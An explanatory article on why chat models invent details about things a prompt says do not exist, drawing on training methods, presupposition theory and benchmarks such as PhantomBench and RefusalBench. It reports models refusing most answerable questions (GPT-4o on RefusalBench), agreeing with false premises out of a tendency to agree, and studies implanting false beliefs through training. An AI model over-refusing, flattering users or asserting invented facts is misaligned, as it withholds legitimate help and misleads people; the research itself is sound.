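# Why instruction-tuned language models answer questions about things the prompt says do not exist

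## How a chat model is trained, and what it does with an invented name

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The program is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that, after learning to predict text, were given a good deal more training to answer questions.

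Chat models also answer questions that have no answer. If a user asks for the date of a conference that never took place, the model may well give one. Even when the user says in the same message that no such conference exists, the model may describe it and then deny its existence a sentence or two later. Some proposed explanations attribute this to training and others to how the model generates a reply, so a rough outline of both comes first.

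### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts with a vast body of text, most of it from the web. At every position in the text, the model outputs probabilities for the next token, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these predictions. For a text of three tokens it is P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b), where the bar means "given". Training raises this product across the whole body of text. The formula doesn't include truth, so training adjusts the weights to fit a false sentence on a web page just as it does for a true one. A model gets good at facts only because facts help to predict text that mostly states them correctly.

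The result is a base model. In Lambert's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" correctly with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with the same question about Germany, because lists of questions look like that. So when a base model produces a founding date for something nobody founded, it is producing a likely next line, not really answering anyone.

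Developers then train the base model further, a stage known as post-training. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example conversations. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only the tokens of the reply count, so it learns to produce answers rather than more questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, established this approach. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge outputs, and that the fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. Two years later, Tülu 3, an openly documented model, was fine-tuned on about a million examples, most of them generated by other models.

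A demonstration gives the model one good answer to imitate. The second step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses comparisons between answers. People rank several replies to the same prompt, and the developers use these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the replies people prefer. The chat model then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for changing the model too much. Each reply gets a single score for the whole text, and because that score predicts what people would prefer, an inaccurate reply can score higher than an accurate one.

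The two steps together reduced made-up content. On tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it was trained from. GPT-3 had gone through neither step, so these figures do not isolate the effect of RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT still makes up facts and can miss a false premise in an instruction. A request for details about an invented thing is one example of a false premise, and a request that also says the thing does not exist is a much narrower one.

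The third step replaces the learned judge with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits mathematics and coding because a computer can check an answer against a known solution, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and verifiable rewards teach judgment. "Judgment" may be too strong a word, since an exact-match check establishes only that a particular answer was correct. Developers rely heavily on this method to make reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. DeepSeek R1 made the method famous. Post-training took only about 5% of the computing for that model, and developers have since used far more computing for it.

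Real training recipes are more complicated than three consecutive steps. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training. Some developers now train separate specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then train one final model to match them. Companies also publish little about their training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training process as pretraining followed by post-training, without breaking post-training into steps. Outsiders therefore have little evidence about which step gave a commercial model a particular habit. Open projects such as Tülu 3 are much easier to analyze because they publish their data and recipes.

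Researchers also disagree about how much post-training can add. LIMA, a paper Lambert quotes, argued that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. Lambert thinks this undersells post-training, especially now that reinforcement learning takes so much more of the computing, but grants that light post-training mostly draws out what the base model already had. When a model is asked about an invented name, its post-training may therefore have built something new into the response, as Lambert's view allows, or at most selected among the base model's existing ways of responding, which include fluently making things up.

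### Weights and prompt

A trained model can draw on its weights and on the prompt. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) uses the standard term "parametric knowledge" for what a model learns in training and stores in its weights. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it begins to reply.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give two contrasting examples in *Memory vs. Context?*. To complete "The capital of Hungary is", a model has to get Budapest from its weights. But when the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" comes before a question about Poland's capital, the prompt conflicts with the weights. They ran conflicting prompts like this through 31 open models. On capitals, the models gave the memorised city about 30% of the time on average, and larger models tended to do so more often than small ones.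 The wording at the end of the prompt also made a large difference. With the false statement present in both cases, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B never favoured the memorised capital when the prompt ended in a plain question, but favoured it 95% of the time when the prompt ended in "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words with another country.

Repeating the false statement in the prompt made models more likely to answer in line with it. When the statement appeared twice, models of every size in Pythia, a family of base models, did so in 85 to 97% of cases.

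Other work differs on how closely models follow the prompt. Augenstein writes that models often ignore a prompt that conflicts with what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of the five models tested followed the prompt's source at least 94% of the time when it was the only source and nothing in the prompt evoked the competing knowledge. How firmly a model had learned the original fact made little difference. Both descriptions could be true of the same model, given how much a change of wording affected Qwen3-14B. Still, models seem more likely to follow a prompt that makes a plain statement and then asks a plain question.

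All these experiments concern real things and swap one fact for another, so the prompt contains an answer the model can copy, such as "London" in "The capital of Poland is London". A statement that something does not exist rules out an answer without supplying another. For example, a sentence denying that a conference exists gives the model no date to copy, and this difference may matter.

### One token at a time

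A chat model receives the whole conversation as one string of tokens. As Lambert explains, software wraps the developer's instructions and the user's message in special markers that show who wrote each, then adds a marker that opens the model's turn. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the string. The model then runs again on the longer string, and the process repeats until the model produces the marker that closes its turn.

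When tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to different replies on different runs, so one bad reply shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next one, along with the user's words, and the process has no step for deleting a word already written. A reasoning model can write a draft first, but the draft is also made of tokens, and the text that follows depends on it in the same way.

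### A conference that does not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created the conference name "Methods in Intelligent Human" for a benchmark of invented names. They joined "Methods in", a common phrase in conference titles, to the fragment "Intelligent Human". The result sounds slightly odd, but perhaps no odder than some real conference names. They kept only names with no match in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text, so it is very unlikely, though not impossible, that a conference with this name ever took place.

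"Computational Methods in Systems Biology" is a real conference, so its name has a referent, the thing in the world that a name or description picks out. "Methods in Intelligent Human" has no referent, but a question about it can be just as grammatical. Someone who sincerely asks "When was Methods in Intelligent Human first held?" assumes that there was such a conference. That assumption is called the question's presupposition. The question "Is Methods in Intelligent Human a real conference?" does not presuppose that the conference exists.

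The following two replies to the question about the date are illustrations, not model outputs. The first is "Methods in Intelligent Human was first held in Vienna in 2011 and brought together researchers in psychology and computing." The second is "There is no conference called Methods in Intelligent Human, as far as I know, so I can't give you a date."

The first reply is a hallucination, a confident statement by a model that neither its input nor the facts support. Jung and Gonen point out that any information about a thing that does not exist counts as a hallucination, so invented names make hallucinations easy to spot. Their example of a real failure, a reply from Google's model Gemma 3 12B, uses this same name. The correct reply is an abstention, in which the model declines to supply the requested detail because the thing does not exist or because the model has no information about it.

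The model's weights contain no information about this conference, but they contain a lot about how sentences on conferences usually go. Once a reply begins with the conference's name and "was first held in", the likely continuations are places and years, and the model will produce one of them, such as Vienna, whether or not any is right. If the reply begins with "There is no", different continuations are likely.

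A model that abstains more often can also give fewer correct answers. Anthropic grades its models' answers on a test of factual knowledge as correct, incorrect or abstentions, and found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. The test does not put a nonexistence claim in the prompt, but the same trade-off applies. A model that abstained at every unfamiliar name would never answer "Vienna in 2011" about an invented conference, but it would also fail to answer questions about many small conferences that do exist.

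The user could add a sentence, making the message "When was Methods in Intelligent Human first held? No conference of this name exists." The added sentence is a nonexistence statement, a sentence in the prompt saying that a named thing does not exist. A failing reply, again only an illustration, would be "Methods in Intelligent Human was first held in Vienna in 2011. However, no conference of this name exists." An invented place and date would be fine in a short story about an imaginary conference, but the user did not ask for fiction.

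The extra sentence leads the model to deny, at the end of its reply, that the conference exists, but does not stop it from describing the conference at the start. This is puzzling because the case looks easy. A correct reply no longer has to depend on some sign in the model's own workings that the name is unfamiliar, since the prompt contains that reply almost word for word, a few tokens before the model's turn begins. The weights also contain no competing fact about this conference, whereas they do contain the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

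## What the failure is, and how far statements in the prompt prevent it

A reply about "Methods in Intelligent Human" is an example of the failure if three conditions hold:

1. The prompt contains a nonexistence statement about the thing.
2. The reply asserts something about the thing as fact, such as a place or a founding date.
3. A later sentence, or a later turn in the same conversation, denies that the thing exists or otherwise conflicts with the reply.

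If the prompt doesn't say that something doesn't exist, a made-up date for it is an ordinary hallucination, whether or not the model retracts it. If the prompt does say so and the model never retracts the date, the model has hallucinated a date that conflicts with the prompt, without contradicting itself. That is arguably worse for the user, who gets no hint that anything is wrong.

A well-known case involving the seahorse emoji, which does not exist, resembles this failure but is not an example of it, because the prompt did not say that the emoji does not exist. The user had only asked for it. Futurism printed the reply, in which ChatGPT presented a unicorn as the official seahorse emoji, then took it back and suggested a dragon.

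### Fiction, second thoughts and false denials

People often write about things that don't exist, and there is usually nothing wrong with that. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about fictional cities, drugs and words as neither true nor false. The paper pairs a fictional drug with a disease only if the drug treats that disease in the original story. A sentence can therefore be right about a story without making a claim about the world.

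Suppose a user writes, "No conference of this name exists. Invent a history of it for my novel." A model that places the conference in Vienna in 2011 has not failed, because it isn't presenting the history as fact. The same is true of role play while it lasts. But if the user asks a plain question and the model gives the same place and date before adding that the account is imaginary, the reply should count as a failure, because anyone reading it would already have taken the first sentence as fact.

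Models can often tell invented names from real ones when a question puts the choice to them directly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a test of this, in which the researchers asked whether a name was real or fictional and supplied the opening of the answer, "It is". They then compared the probabilities of the next word:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

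In the original model, the average p for real names exceeded the average for invented names by 0.938, where 1 would be a perfect separation. Further training on documents written to implant false facts cut the gap to 0.620. The question in this test offers "fictional" as one of two answers and doesn't presuppose that the thing exists, so a large gap shows only that the model can give the right verdict when asked for one.

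A model's answer is harder to classify when the user may have changed their mind. In the message "No conference called Methods in Intelligent Human exists. When was it first held?", the question comes last, which could mean that the user now thinks the conference exists. If the user adds "Sorry, I was wrong, it does exist", they have withdrawn the denial, and a made-up date is an ordinary hallucination. Without such a sentence, the message is ambiguous, and the best reply points out the conflict. An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by putting the denial after the question.

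A user can also deny something real, as in "No conference called Computational Methods in Systems Biology exists. When was it first held?" A model that corrects the user and gives the true date has answered well, even though it contradicted the prompt. A model that gives the true date and then agrees that the conference doesn't exist meets all three conditions of the definition, but its mistake is agreeing with the user, not giving the date. The definition must therefore be limited to invented names, about which the model has learned no facts that conflict with the prompt.

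### Four prompts that people confuse

Discussions of this failure tend to run together four prompts that give the model quite different information.

| Prompt | Example | What the model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | "When was Methods in Intelligent Human first held?" | Nothing about whether the conference exists, though the question presupposes it |
| Permission to call a question nonsense | "If a question is nonsense, say so. When was Methods in Intelligent Human first held?" | Some questions may be defective |
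| Nonexistence statement | "When was Methods in Intelligent Human first held? No conference of this name exists." | This conference does not exist |
| Ban on a word | "List some conferences on intelligence. Do not mention Methods in Intelligent Human." | The reply must leave this name out |

Most research on invented names gives the model only a question. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination, has ten templates for such questions, including "What do you know about" followed by a type of thing and its made-up name. Jung and Gonen also include questions that leave open whether the thing exists, such as "Is there anything called" followed by the name. In both forms, the user doesn't say whether the thing exists.

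A model that is permitted to reject questions still has to work out which ones to reject. Instructions such as "answer only if you are confident" are similar, except that they concern whether the model has the information to answer, not whether the question makes sense. If the prompt states that something does not exist, the model does not have to work out whether to reject questions that assume it exists.

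A ban on a word and a nonexistence statement call for opposite replies, although they are easy to confuse because both contain a "not" and a name. If the user has said that a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human does not exist, "There is no conference called Methods in Intelligent Human" is a correct reply, but the same reply would violate a ban on the name. A model that uses a banned word has not necessarily said anything false, so the rate at which models break bans does not measure how often they describe things that the user has said do not exist.

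### "Yo be real"

The best-known argument about permission dates from 2022 and concerns GPT-3, which is now outdated. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an article for *The Economist*, Hofstadter described asking GPT-3 absurd questions, such as when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. GPT-3 answered as if this had happened. Hofstadter wrote that GPT-3 "has no sense that its random babbling is random babbling". He thought most users never noticed this hollowness because they asked questions whose answers were already in publicly available text.

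One objection is that nobody had told GPT-3 it could reject a question. Rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, tried a prompt that introduced a series of questions and told the model to answer "yo be real" to any that were nonsense. Rictic reported that GPT-3 could then often tell meaningful questions from nonsense.

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* recounts that Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has, and it answered one. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that such answers depended on the text before the conversation. He added an instruction to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real", along with two examples of such questions. In the post's test of a longer version of this prompt, GPT-3 correctly identified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones.

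The details behind those counts are less encouraging. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because every example in the prompt that began with "How" was nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the prompt fixed this, and the final count treats the hard drive question as a success. GPT-3 also answered "yo be real" to half of the questions that were sensible but unknowable, such as one asking for Larry Page's Gmail password.

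The most damaging results, which the count leaves out, came when the post's author rewrote some of the nonsense examples as sensible questions with similar wording. GPT-3 rejected six of the eight. It answered "yo be real" to "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", presumably because an example in the prompt was about rainbows and Hawaii. This suggests GPT-3 was relying at least partly on resemblance to the examples.

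An announcement also makes the task easier for a statistical reason. Suppose one ordinary question in a thousand is nonsense, so the odds are 1 to 999. To be 80% sure that a particular question is nonsense, which means odds of 4 to 1, a reader needs evidence about 4,000 times as likely to come from a nonsense question as from a sensible one. If an announcement raises the expected share of nonsense to one in four, evidence 12 times as likely is enough. These numbers are illustrative, but a crude cue, such as a country's name next to the name of a bridge, might then be enough. So success under the "yo be real" prompt is weaker evidence of understanding than success without it.

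Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. He also saw a problem in the original prompt, because in normal speech "yo be real" could be a reaction to a question that nobody could expect the other person to answer. The revised prompt therefore allowed three responses, with an example of each: the answer if GPT-3 knew it, "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but GPT-3 didn't know, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense.

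Davis asked about 25 questions and published all those run with this prompt. GPT-3 responded "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, an odd but clear question whose answer is no. It gave the same response when asked whether any Dutch landscape painting hangs within a mile of a hot dog stand. It distinguished a question about the name of the prophet Amos's mother ("I don't know") from one about the name of his pet lobster ("yo be real"). But it also responded "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. When GPT-3 gave a definite answer, it was right five times and wrong twice.

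Davis concluded from a very small sample that GPT-3 separated the three categories better than chance, but not reliably. The result fits the original suspicion well, though it doesn't fully support Hofstadter, since a model with no sensitivity to nonsense should not have beaten chance.

A side result is more relevant to nonexistence statements. Davis also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt, which did not offer "I don't know" as a response. GPT-3 now gave wrong answers to the questions it had previously answered with "I don't know". So GPT-3 could decline to answer, but whether it did depended on which alternatives to answering the prompt listed.

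In 2026 Arena, a company that ranks models, published BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev that uses Hofstadter's style of question. It contains 100 nonsense questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, worded with real technical terms. Three judge models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Partial recognition means the model points out some of the problem but still engages with the premise. Of the three grades, this is the closest to a reply that describes a thing and also denies that it exists.

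Across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, clear pushback ranged from 2% of replies for GPT-4o mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it made several model families worse at detecting nonsense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025 models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time. Because models differ so much, Hofstadter's examples can't support a claim about language models in general. However, the benchmark tests incoherent questions, not questions about a named thing that the user has already said does not exist.

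### When a supplied passage contradicts the question

Many products search for relevant documents and paste them into the prompt before the model answers. A pasted passage may contradict something the user's question assumes. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models and model variants on such cases.

For the single-document version of their test, they started with 100 questions that every leading model in the study answered correctly from the passage provided. They then had language models introduce defects by altering the question or the passage in one of 176 ways. The defects fall into six categories, including ambiguity, missing information and false premises. A false premise here is something the question presupposes and the passage contradicts, such as the existence of a "Mars division". The mildest alterations leave the question answerable, so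 a model that refuses everything also does badly. The prompt told each model either to answer or to return a code giving the reason for refusing, so every test explicitly permitted refusal.

The item "Phantom Product Line" comes closest to a nonexistence statement. According to its passage, a product called Model Z "was never released", and the question is about the product's sales. This isn't quite the same as a nonexistence statement, because an unreleased product may exist as a prototype, and the statement comes from a supplied document rather than the person asking the question.

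Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on the single-document test, at 73.0%. In a version with several documents per question, it fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. A refusal counts as correct only if the model also gives the right reason, so these figures don't show that models make something up a quarter to a half of the time.

Suppose a model answers the question about Model Z with the code for missing information because the passage contains no sales figures. The test marks this wrong because the right code is the one for a false premise, but the model hasn't made anything up. The models used the missing-information code as a catch-all, and it accounted for a quarter of their responses on the single-document test. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but chose the right reason only 54.1% of the time. It also refused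 more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, so its low rate of missed refusals came from refusing far too often.

Models refused more often as the defects became more severe, which suggests that an unmistakable contradiction, such as a plain denial, may help. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 tokens before answering improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. The overall scores pool six kinds of defect, most of them unrelated to whether something exists, so they don't measure how often models fail when a passage denies the existence of what the question asks about.

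### A warning about invented medical details

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi model assurance analysis*, measured the effect of a warning more directly. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, and ran them through six models. The invented details included a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. In one reply, a model described the invented "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhea and poor absorption in the gut.

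On average, the models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of cases. With a warning in the prompt, the rate fell to 44%.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |

The average error rate fell by a third, and GPT-4o's fell by more than half. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, described this as cutting the errors "nearly in half", which overstates the average drop. GPT-4o still accepted invented medical details in 23% of cases, which is far from safe.

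According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the warning was a single line stating that the information provided might be inaccurate. It did not say that anything was invented, so the model still had to identify which test or symptom was false. The remaining 44% could therefore come from models that did not detect the invented detail, models that detected it and elaborated anyway, or both.

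Telling the model that something does not exist would help separate these explanations. If the prompt said "There is no laboratory test called serum neurostatin", the model would not need to detect that the name was invented, so any remaining errors would have another cause. A large drop in errors would suggest that failure to detect invented names was the main problem. The reported comparison between a general warning and no warning can't separate these explanations, and it would be wrong to quote 44% as the rate at which models ignore a user who says that something does not exist.

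### Plain statements that a thing does not exist

As of December 2026, no published controlled experiment seems to have tested prompts that simply state that something does not exist. The demonstrations shared on forums use related prompts, such as one that gives permission with "yo be real" or one that just asks for the seahorse emoji. The failure may well be real and easy to reproduce, but nobody seems to have published how often it happens.

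An experimenter could test this directly without much difficulty by asking the same question about a few hundred invented names, with and without a statement that the thing does not exist, and running each prompt many times. The experimenter would need to count replies that only describe the thing separately from replies that describe it and then say it does not exist. Including some real but obscure names would show whether the models had simply started refusing everything.

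The evidence on permission and warnings gives some reason to expect that a flat statement would help, since it is more specific than either and leaves less to infer. How much it would help is uncertain, because models can recognize a disclaimer and still change in the direction of the text it disclaims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers trained models further on false documents that carried explicit labels, such as "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan". When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily picked out a detailed disclaimer and recognized the documents as false. Training on the documents could still increase the models' belief in the false claims, although the labels weakened the effect. This happened through changes to the weights, so it isn't evidence about the effect of a sentence in a prompt.

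The case of "bixonimania" is less similar to this failure than it appears. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented this eye condition. According to Mind Matters, the team's fake papers included the words "this entire paper is made up". Futurism reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity still treated the disease as real, and that ChatGPT first called it probably made up, then called it real a few days later.

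This case includes a written denial, a false description and a reversal, but they didn't all occur in one exchange. Nobody has shown that any chatbot's prompt contained the sentence from the papers. A chatbot might have got the name from a summary or another website. ChatGPT also gave its two answers days apart, so the reversal may only be a difference between two separate runs.

The closest controlled evidence comes from linguistics. "John owns a dog. It has a red collar" is a normal pair of sentences. "John doesn't own a dog. It has a red collar" is odd, because the first sentence leaves no dog for "it" to refer to. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 were sensitive to this difference. For each opening sentence C, they compared a continuation R that refers to the dog with a neutral continuation N, such as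 "It is not a big deal":

P(R | C) / (P(R | C) + P(N | C))

The value should be higher after "John owns a dog" than after "John doesn't own a dog", and it was for almost every pair of this kind. But a model could pass by learning that remarks like "it's not a big deal" often follow negative sentences, without connecting the negation to the dog.

So Schuster and Linzen ran a harder test with two things in the same sentence. After "Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat", a continuation about the color of the shirt should be more probable than one about the color of the hat. GPT-3 did best, but its choices changed with the order of the words. Zhu and Frank (2024) report in *LIEDER* that GPT-3 succeeded only slightly more than half the time when it had to choose correctly for all four arrangements of the same nouns and clauses.

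Schuster and Linzen also let the two largest models, GPT-3 and GPT-2 XL, write their own continuations, beginning with "the". A graduate student in linguistics marked what each continuation referred to. GPT-3 referred to the thing the opening sentence had not introduced in 21.1% of cases, and GPT-2 XL did so in 22.3%. For example, after a sentence about somebody who knitted a hat but failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 wrote about the bag. These figures also cover sentences with "doubt" and "wants", so they aren't a rate for plain negation.

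Newer models did much better on a simpler comparison. Zhu and Frank tested versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 and two OpenAI models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. All scored at or near the maximum on assigning "The dog is very cute" a higher probability when one of two people owned a dog than when neither did. This is good evidence that the negation affects these models' predictions. They could still write about the missing dog, because a continuation can be less probable than in another context and still be probable enough to appear.

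These experiments also leave out the peculiar feature of the chat case, which is a question that assumes the existence of something the prompt has ruled out. The models only had to continue a text that said John had no dog, and nobody asked them when the dog was born. A less important difference is that other dogs can exist even if John doesn't own one, whereas nobody can hold a conference that does not exist.

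## Why a question about a thing invites an answer as if it existed

Anyone who answers "When was Methods in Intelligent Human first held?" with a date accepts that the conference took place, even though the question doesn't state it. Philosophers have argued about sentences with this kind of unstated assumption for more than a century, usually with the example "The present king of France is bald."

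### The present King of France

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, analysed the sentence "The present King of France is bald" at a time when France had no king. He took it to mean that exactly one person is now King of France and that this person is bald. The first part is false, so the whole sentence is false. "The present King of France is not bald" has two readings. It is false if it means that France has a king who is not bald, and true if it means only that France does not have a bald king.

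Russell treated a name such as "Apollo" as short for a description, for example "the sun-god". This removes the puzzle of how we can deny that a thing exists when the denial seems to need that thing to talk about. On Russell's view, "No conference called Methods in Intelligent Human exists" means that nothing fits the description. That claim makes sense and is true without referring to an unreal conference.

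Strawson (1950) rejected Russell's account in *On Referring*. According to the university notes *Strawson on Referring*, he objected that people can say something true or false about an object only if they have first referred to one. There is no King of France to refer to, so the question of whether the remark about baldness is true does not arise.

Whether Russell or Strawson was right makes little difference when judging a chatbot's reply. Because the event doesn't exist, "Methods in Intelligent Human was first held in Vienna in 2011" is false on Russell's view and neither true nor false on Strawson's. No date would make it true on either view, so a correct reply has to reject the question's assumption that the event exists.

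People often accept a presupposition that is new to them instead of rejecting it. If someone remarks that all Fred's children are asleep, listeners who had never heard of any children will normally assume that Fred has some and carry on. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called this accommodation. Suppose somebody says something at time t that is acceptable only if P is presupposed, and nobody was presupposing P just before. On Lewis's account, other things being equal and "within certain limits", P becomes part of what the participants take for granted at t.

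Lewis compared this with baseball, where a batter needs four balls to walk to first base. A batter who walks after three has broken the rules, and the score doesn't change to make the walk correct. In conversation, the score is what people take for granted, and it does tend to change to make a remark acceptable, as long as nobody objects. This is sensible between people, since someone who mentions Fred's children usually knows whether Fred has any, but it doesn't change what exists.

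### A denial and a question in the same message

The message "X does not exist. When was X founded?" denies that X exists and then presupposes that it does. Read literally, Lewis's rule doesn't clearly forbid accommodating that presupposition. It requires only that nobody was already presupposing that X exists, and nobody was, because the user had just denied it. Only the phrase "within certain limits" could block the new presupposition, and Lewis left those limits open. *Philosophy of Language*, a handout from MIT, says that a presupposition may fill a gap but questions whether people give up prior beliefs to make room for it. Usually they don't. Someone who has just heard that Fred is childless, and then hears that Fred's children are asleep, will probably ask what is going on.

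The case is easier when the denial follows the question, as in "When was X founded? X does not exist." The second sentence is the kind of objection Lewis had in mind, although it comes from the person who asked the question. The presupposition that X exists should then lapse, so accommodation does not justify giving a date.

A cooperative listener could point out the conflict, but could also read "does not exist" charitably as "no longer exists", which removes the contradiction. "The Soviet Union does not exist. When was it founded?" is abrupt, but it has an ordinary answer, 1922. A model that interprets the user's denial this way and then gives a date for an invented conference has made up a fact, but it has not ignored the denial. An experimenter could rule out this reading by writing "has never existed".

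Politeness might also make a listener accommodate a false assumption. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, imagine that Peter asks Mary how old the king of France is. Mary ought to tell Peter that France has no king, but this would embarrass him, and people tend to avoid contradicting each other. If she says "65", Peter will conclude that she also believes the king exists.

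To test whether language models accept false presuppositions, researchers asked three models about the positions of German political parties. Some questions were direct, such as whether it is true that a party supports a policy. Others were loaded with a false presupposition, such as whether voters resented the fact that a party opposed border controls, when the party actually supported them. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly, but it accepted the false presupposition in 41.4% of its replies to loaded questions and rejected it in 38.1%. The remaining replies were too imprecise to classify.

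Ignorance explains only some of this. The researchers asked GPT-4o direct questions about each fact six times in all. For facts it got right all six times, it still rejected the false presupposition in all three of its replies to only about 53% of the loaded questions. It also did much better on direct questions when the right answer was yes (89.5%) than when it was no (63.6%), which fits a tendency to agree.

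Politeness explains invented answers less well when the user has already said that the thing does not exist. A user who has written "No conference of this name exists" will hardly be embarrassed if the model agrees. If avoiding disagreement were the main cause of invented answers, adding such a statement to the prompt should remove most of them.

### How PhantomBench varies the question

Jung and Gonen published PhantomBench, the benchmark that includes Methods in Intelligent Human, in June 2026. Its questions about invented things differ in whether they presuppose that those things exist. It contains 62,411 invented concepts, of which 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are names of events, creative works and places. Nearly half of the concepts are medical terms.

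A program made each term by replacing half the words in a real one, sometimes with blends. For instance, it joined parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It built names such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human" the same way.

A second program then discarded anything that appeared in Dolma, a collection of web pages, academic papers, books and other text. It tried four capitalizations but looked only for exact matches. A concept coined after 2023, when the collection ends, could also have passed this check. Two human raters found the invented concepts about as plausible as rare real ones, though the invented names were less specific.

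Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six of them on the whole benchmark and the rest on smaller parts. Those six hallucinated in 16.2% of replies when asked whether the thing exists, and in 33.4% when asked what it means. Any reply that didn't abstain counted as a hallucination, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the 21 models, judged whether each reply abstained.

The rate varied widely between models. Over all the questions, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated replies for five models on a subset of 1,200 invented names.

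| Model | Whether it exists | What it is | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.0 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, is the clearest example of what presupposition seems to do. It almost never answered yes when asked directly whether an invented name was real, but it answered a question about the place as if it existed four times out of five. These were separate conversations, so the model didn't contradict itself within a single reply. It could evidently give the right verdict, but the question about the place usually didn't elicit it.

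Presupposition can't fully explain the hallucinations, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally badly on all four questions about names. Llama 3.1 8B went against the pattern. On invented terms, it hallucinated in 14.3% of replies about whether a term exists, but in only 0.9% of replies about its date. Three of the six main models did better on dates than on existence for terms, although only Llama did so for names.

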